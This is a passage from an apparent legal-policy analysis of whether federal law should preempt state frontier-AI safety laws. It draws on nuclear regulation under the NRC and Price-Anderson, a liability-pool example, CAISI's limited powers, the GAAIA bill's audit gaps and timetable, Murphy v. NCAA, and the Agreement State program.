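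Preserving state lawsuits would keep the tension that White accepted in *Silkwood*. A federal agency could find a model safe enough to release, and an Ohio jury could later find that releasing it was negligent. The developer might then rely on *Geier*, the airbag case, in which a savings clause did not protect the suit. To rule out that defense, Congress would have to say explicitly that federal approval does not protect a developer from liability.

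### Who would pay for a $20 billion attack

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down hospital networks in several states, causing $20 billion in losses. The developer has $1 billion of liability insurance and could pay another $4 billion before running out of money. Nobody can recover anything from the criminals. A jury finds that the developer was careless and, where the law allows, holds it responsible for the whole loss.

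Suppose also that Congress could have set up a pool like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, in which each of ten developers would have to pay up to $0.8 billion after a catastrophe. The law would cap total liability at $9 billion, the sum of the responsible developer's insurance and the ten maximum contributions.

| Design | Developer's insurer | Developer | Nine other developers | Loss left with victims |
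|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for third-party crimes, including compensation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 billion |
| Federal duty of care that only the government enforces, with no state suits | $0 | $0, apart from any fine | $0 | $20 billion |
| Federal duty of care with suits by victims | $1 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
| State lawsuits fully preserved | $1 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $15 billion |
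| Price-Anderson type of pool | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $11 billion |

The victims' own insurers might cover some of the loss in the last column, and Congress might vote to cover more.

Even if state law were fully preserved, victims would bear three quarters of the loss because the developer could not pay for it. They could recover even less in some states, where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there blamed the criminals for 90 percent of the harm, the developer would owe only $2 billion.

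The pool gives victims $9 billion instead of $5 billion, but it cuts the careless developer's own payment from $4 billion to $0.8 billion, which weakens its reason to be careful. Congress could leave the liability of the developer that caused the harm uncapped and make it pay all it can before the others contribute. In this example, it would pay $4 billion and the other nine would together pay $7.2 billion. With the insurance, victims would receive $12.2 billion.

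A pool would be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power. The owners of 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they vary widely in size. The state laws count a developer as large once its revenue passes $500 million, so a payment of $800 million could bankrupt the smallest members. The Price-Anderson Act deals with this problem by limiting payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, an owner would take more than six years to pay its full share, and victims might have to wait. The NRC can also easily make reactor owners join, because they need a federal license to operate. Congress would have to find another way to make AI developers take part.

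Even without a pool, Congress could copy one feature of the nuclear scheme and require developers whose models contribute to a catastrophe to give up the defense that they were not at fault. Victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to their injuries, but they would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, so courts would not have to choose between a state and a federal standard of care.

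## Whether a federal regulator exists to fill the field

Congress could leave reactor safety to the NRC because the commission has the staff and the legal powers to regulate it. No federal agency has comparable powers over frontier AI. If Congress barred states from regulating catastrophic risk today, little would constrain developers except their own promises and a few federal laws written for other purposes.

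### The NRC and CAISI

A reactor's NRC license sets binding conditions on how the plant operates. The commission can change those conditions, fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

NRC inspectors work full time at every operating plant. The owner must give them office space and let them go wherever regular employees can. The commission limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they watch.

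CAISI, the federal AI testing center, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. In August 2024 its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But developers do not have to sign such agreements, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

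President Trump added another voluntary program in June 2026. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads it and tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can give the government early access to a model, but officials have no authority to approve or block its launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

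| | NRC | Federal oversight of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licenses every commercial reactor | No license to train or release a model |
| Safety rules | Binding, including radiation limits | None specific to frontier models |
| Staff | About 2,800 positions requested for fiscal 2026 | CAISI has had dozens of employees |
| Budget | About $970 million requested for fiscal 2026 | Up to about $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
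| Access | Inspectors stationed at each plant | Only what the developer agrees to |
| Sanctions | Fines above $350,000 per violation per day, shutdown orders, loss of license | None for refusing CAISI's tests |

An AI regulator might not need to be as large as the NRC, because only a few companies train frontier models, while the NRC oversees 95 reactors as well as fuel plants and waste. CAISI's lack of legal power is harder to overcome, because even with ten times its budget, it could not make a developer hand over a model for testing.

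### The export controls on Fable 5

The federal government's strongest known action against a frontier model was the Commerce Department's export-control order of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the order also covered another model, Mythos 5, and applied to people inside the United States as well as abroad. Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own employees, according to DW.

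Anthropic presumably disabled both models for everyone because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required," as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

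The order against Anthropic was legally binding while it lasted, and willfully violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, so Anthropic had little chance to contest the order.

The government can therefore act quickly without an AI regulator. But export law controls who receives a technology and sets no general safety standard for what American customers may use. It also gives Commerce no routine way to inspect a developer that has no foreign customers or staff. Occasional orders of this kind are not pervasive enough for a court to infer field preemption, so they would be unlikely to displace California's SB 53.

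### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control in the two-page document:

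- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and hacking risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some at a meeting with federal officials on December 3. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to convene its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

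None of these commitments is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord gives no federal agency the power to license the auditors or reject a company's internal standards as too weak.

Some of the promises could be enforced indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, which might include one that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so California could penalize one that wrote the accord's controls into its framework and then ignored them. If Congress displaced SB 53 and relied on the accord instead, it would remove one of the few ways to enforce the accord.

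The officials overseeing the accord belong to a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. In October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification," but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

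### What GAAIA would have added

GAAIA would have turned CAISI into a regulator. It would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, about ten times CAISI's recent funding, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, as the NRC does to license holders, and pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries.

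The U.S. House text would have required auditors to show CAISI that they were independent of the AI industry and that their testing methods were adequate. CAISI would have had to revoke the license of any auditor whose methods became obsolete or who approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. Large developers would have had to give auditors access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

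The draft's weakness was in enforcing an auditor's recommendations. If an auditor found that a model gave real help to someone making a pathogen and recommended stronger safeguards, the developer would have to report what action, "if any," it had taken in response, and the auditor would have to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, denying access, not filing its report, keeping no records or lying. But the section listed no penalty for a developer that truthfully reported doing nothing.

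Bullock thinks CAISI might have closed this gap by regulation, but he warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that find new powers in broad statutes. The Commerce Department could also have written rules on how developers must assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Trahan's office indicated it might fix the problem in a later draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act apparently kept the gap but added emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks.

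Another clause barred any government from using information "to regulate an activity" of a company if the company had given CAISI that information under the center's list of duties. Because the list included reviewing audits, a developer could have argued in court that CAISI could read an audit but not act on it. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they also told CAISI to refer audit findings to the attorney general.

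The draft's timetable would have created a further problem.

| Time after enactment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Immediately, it appears | States can no longer enforce laws specifically regulating model development |
| 60 days | Deadline to establish CAISI under the new law |
| About 5 months | Deadline to appoint its director |
| 180 days | Deadline to open a channel for incident reports |
| 1 year | First safety frameworks due, and large developers must have hired licensed auditors |
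| 3 years | CAISI's new powers, the main federal duties and the preemption all expire |

Even if CAISI had met every deadline, the audits would have lasted only two years. Within the first year, CAISI would have had to propose licensing rules, consider public comments, issue final rules and approve auditors. Otherwise developers would have had a legal duty to hire licensed auditors when there were none.

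### Preemption without regulation

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting. When New Jersey repealed some of its own betting bans in 2014, sports leagues sued, arguing that the repeal amounted to authorization. The Court sided with New Jersey because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass or keep.

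The sports leagues argued that the 1992 law was ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito answered that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private parties rather than states. The ban on authorizing sports betting failed the second requirement because it gave private parties no rights and imposed no duties on them.

Alito had to distinguish the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose preemption clause is also worded as a ban on certain state laws. He relied on the clause's effect, which is to give airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes "subject only to certain (federal) constraints." A state that tries to control fares violates that right, so the clause does regulate private parties.

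A similar argument might have saved the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters could say it gave developers a federal right to build models without state interference. Opponents could answer that the airline clause was part of a statute that still regulated airlines in other ways, whereas the moratorium came with no federal rules on AI safety. The Court has not decided how much federal regulation, if any, must accompany such a right. Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 and has not imposed a federal tax in its place.

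*Murphy* therefore gives state AI laws little protection. It would probably defeat a federal statute that only told state legislatures not to regulate AI, but Congress could achieve nearly the same result by giving developers a right to train models free of state rules. GAAIA would have been even less vulnerable to a *Murphy* challenge, because it also imposed federal duties on frontier developers.

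A federal agency's inaction is much less likely to displace state law if Congress has not expressly preempted that law. In 1990 the Coast Guard decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats. A boat's propeller later killed Jeanne Sprietsma, and her husband sued the engine maker for not fitting a guard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead because the Coast Guard had declined to require guards without forbidding states to require them. If CAISI studied a danger and did nothing, a developer would have trouble arguing that this inaction displaced state law.

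### Building the agency first

Bullock points out that a competent agency takes a long time to build. That is a good reason to start building one now, but not a reason for states to lose their powers as soon as that work begins.

The better argument for combining preemption with federal oversight is political. Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted oversight, and Bullock describes GAAIA as a compromise in which each accepted what the other wanted. Without preemption, Republicans and the industry might never agree to a regulator. The two bills of November 2026 weaken this argument, though neither has passed. Both would create federal oversight without displacing stronger state laws, and a Utah Republican helped write one of them.

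Critics reply that states would lose their powers before the new regulator was operating. If Congress had enacted GAAIA on January 1, 2027, Illinois's audits, due to begin a year later, would probably never have started. Federal audits were due to begin the same day, but if CAISI had finished its rules 18 months late, the audits would have started in July 2029 and the requirement would have expired six months later. For most of the three years after enactment, no law would have required an outside audit of any frontier developer.

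Nuclear power avoided such a gap because the Atomic Energy Commission was already licensing reactors when Congress divided authority in 1959.

### When the only regulator fails

An agency that works well can still make a serious mistake, and exclusive authority prevents states from correcting it. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant and wanted it shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

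The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely due to a desire to spare the owner expense. Ohio could not have ordered the plant to close sooner on safety grounds.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a more basic conflict, because its job was to both promote and regulate nuclear power. That was a major reason Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. GAAIA would have recreated the conflict by requiring CAISI to maintain American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption, while also making CAISI responsible for licensing safety auditors.

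A federal regulator could also act too slowly. The NRC took about six years to certify NuScale's first small reactor design, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. If a federal agency needed even two years to write a rule on a new danger, and states could not act in the meantime, nobody would regulate the models that first created that danger.

Political control may be the greatest risk for AI regulation. The NRC has five commissioners with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These protections did not stop Trump from firing a commissioner in 2025 and ordering the NRC to speed up licensing and reconsider its radiation standards. CAISI has fewer protections because no statute establishes it, so a commerce secretary can redirect or close it. GAAIA would have established it in statute but kept it under the secretary. An administration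 that opposed AI regulation could then have kept the exclusive authority without using it.

### Linking preemption to federal performance

Congress could reduce these risks by following the railroad safety statute, which leaves a state law in force until a federal rule replaces it. Illinois's audit would continue until CAISI had issued final rules, licensed enough auditors and received the first federal audit reports. Preemption should depend on an event that a court can verify, because it might begin too soon if the commerce secretary could just announce that the system was ready.

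An expiry date would work better if it ran from that event. GAAIA's three years would have started at enactment, so any delay in building the regulator would have left less time for regulating. Congress could also have preemption end early if the agency lost its funding or missed its deadlines for reviewing audits. States could then enforce their old laws again, although they would need to rebuild their enforcement staff.

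State enforcement of federal rules only partly remedies federal neglect. Under both GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could have sued developers, but a federal suit over the same violation would have taken priority. An administration friendly to the developer could have sued first and settled for a small sum. Congress could let a state object to such a settlement in court.

### The Agreement State program

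Nuclear law also lets the federal government hand authority back to states. Under the 1959 amendment, the NRC can sign an agreement that lets a state license and inspect certain radioactive materials, such as those hospitals use to treat cancer or those builders use to check welds. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962. About 40 states now have one, and they supervise nearly 90% of the country's licenses for these materials.

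The governor must certify that the state's program will protect public health and safety. The NRC must then find the program adequate and compatible with its own. Some state rules, such as basic radiation limits, must be essentially the same as the federal ones, while others may be stricter. The NRC reviews each program every few years and can suspend or end a state's agreement. A state can also withdraw, as Idaho did in 1991.

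The NRC keeps authority over reactors no matter how competent a state becomes, so the law delegates smaller, more familiar hazards to the states and keeps the largest ones federal.

Congress could copy this arrangement by letting CAISI delegate some audits to states, perhaps for models that pose less risk, while keeping the most capable models under federal control. But unlike a hospital's radioactive source, which is in one state, a model is available in every state, so each developer would need a single supervising state. For many of the largest developers, that would be California. People in Ohio would then depend on California's inspectors, though the inspectors would apply federal standards.

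The NRC also had expertise to share with the states, whereas CAISI has never supervised a mandatory audit. A more practical version for AI might instead move duties from the states to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois would keep operating their programs under federal agreements, and CAISI would take over each duty once it showed it could perform it.
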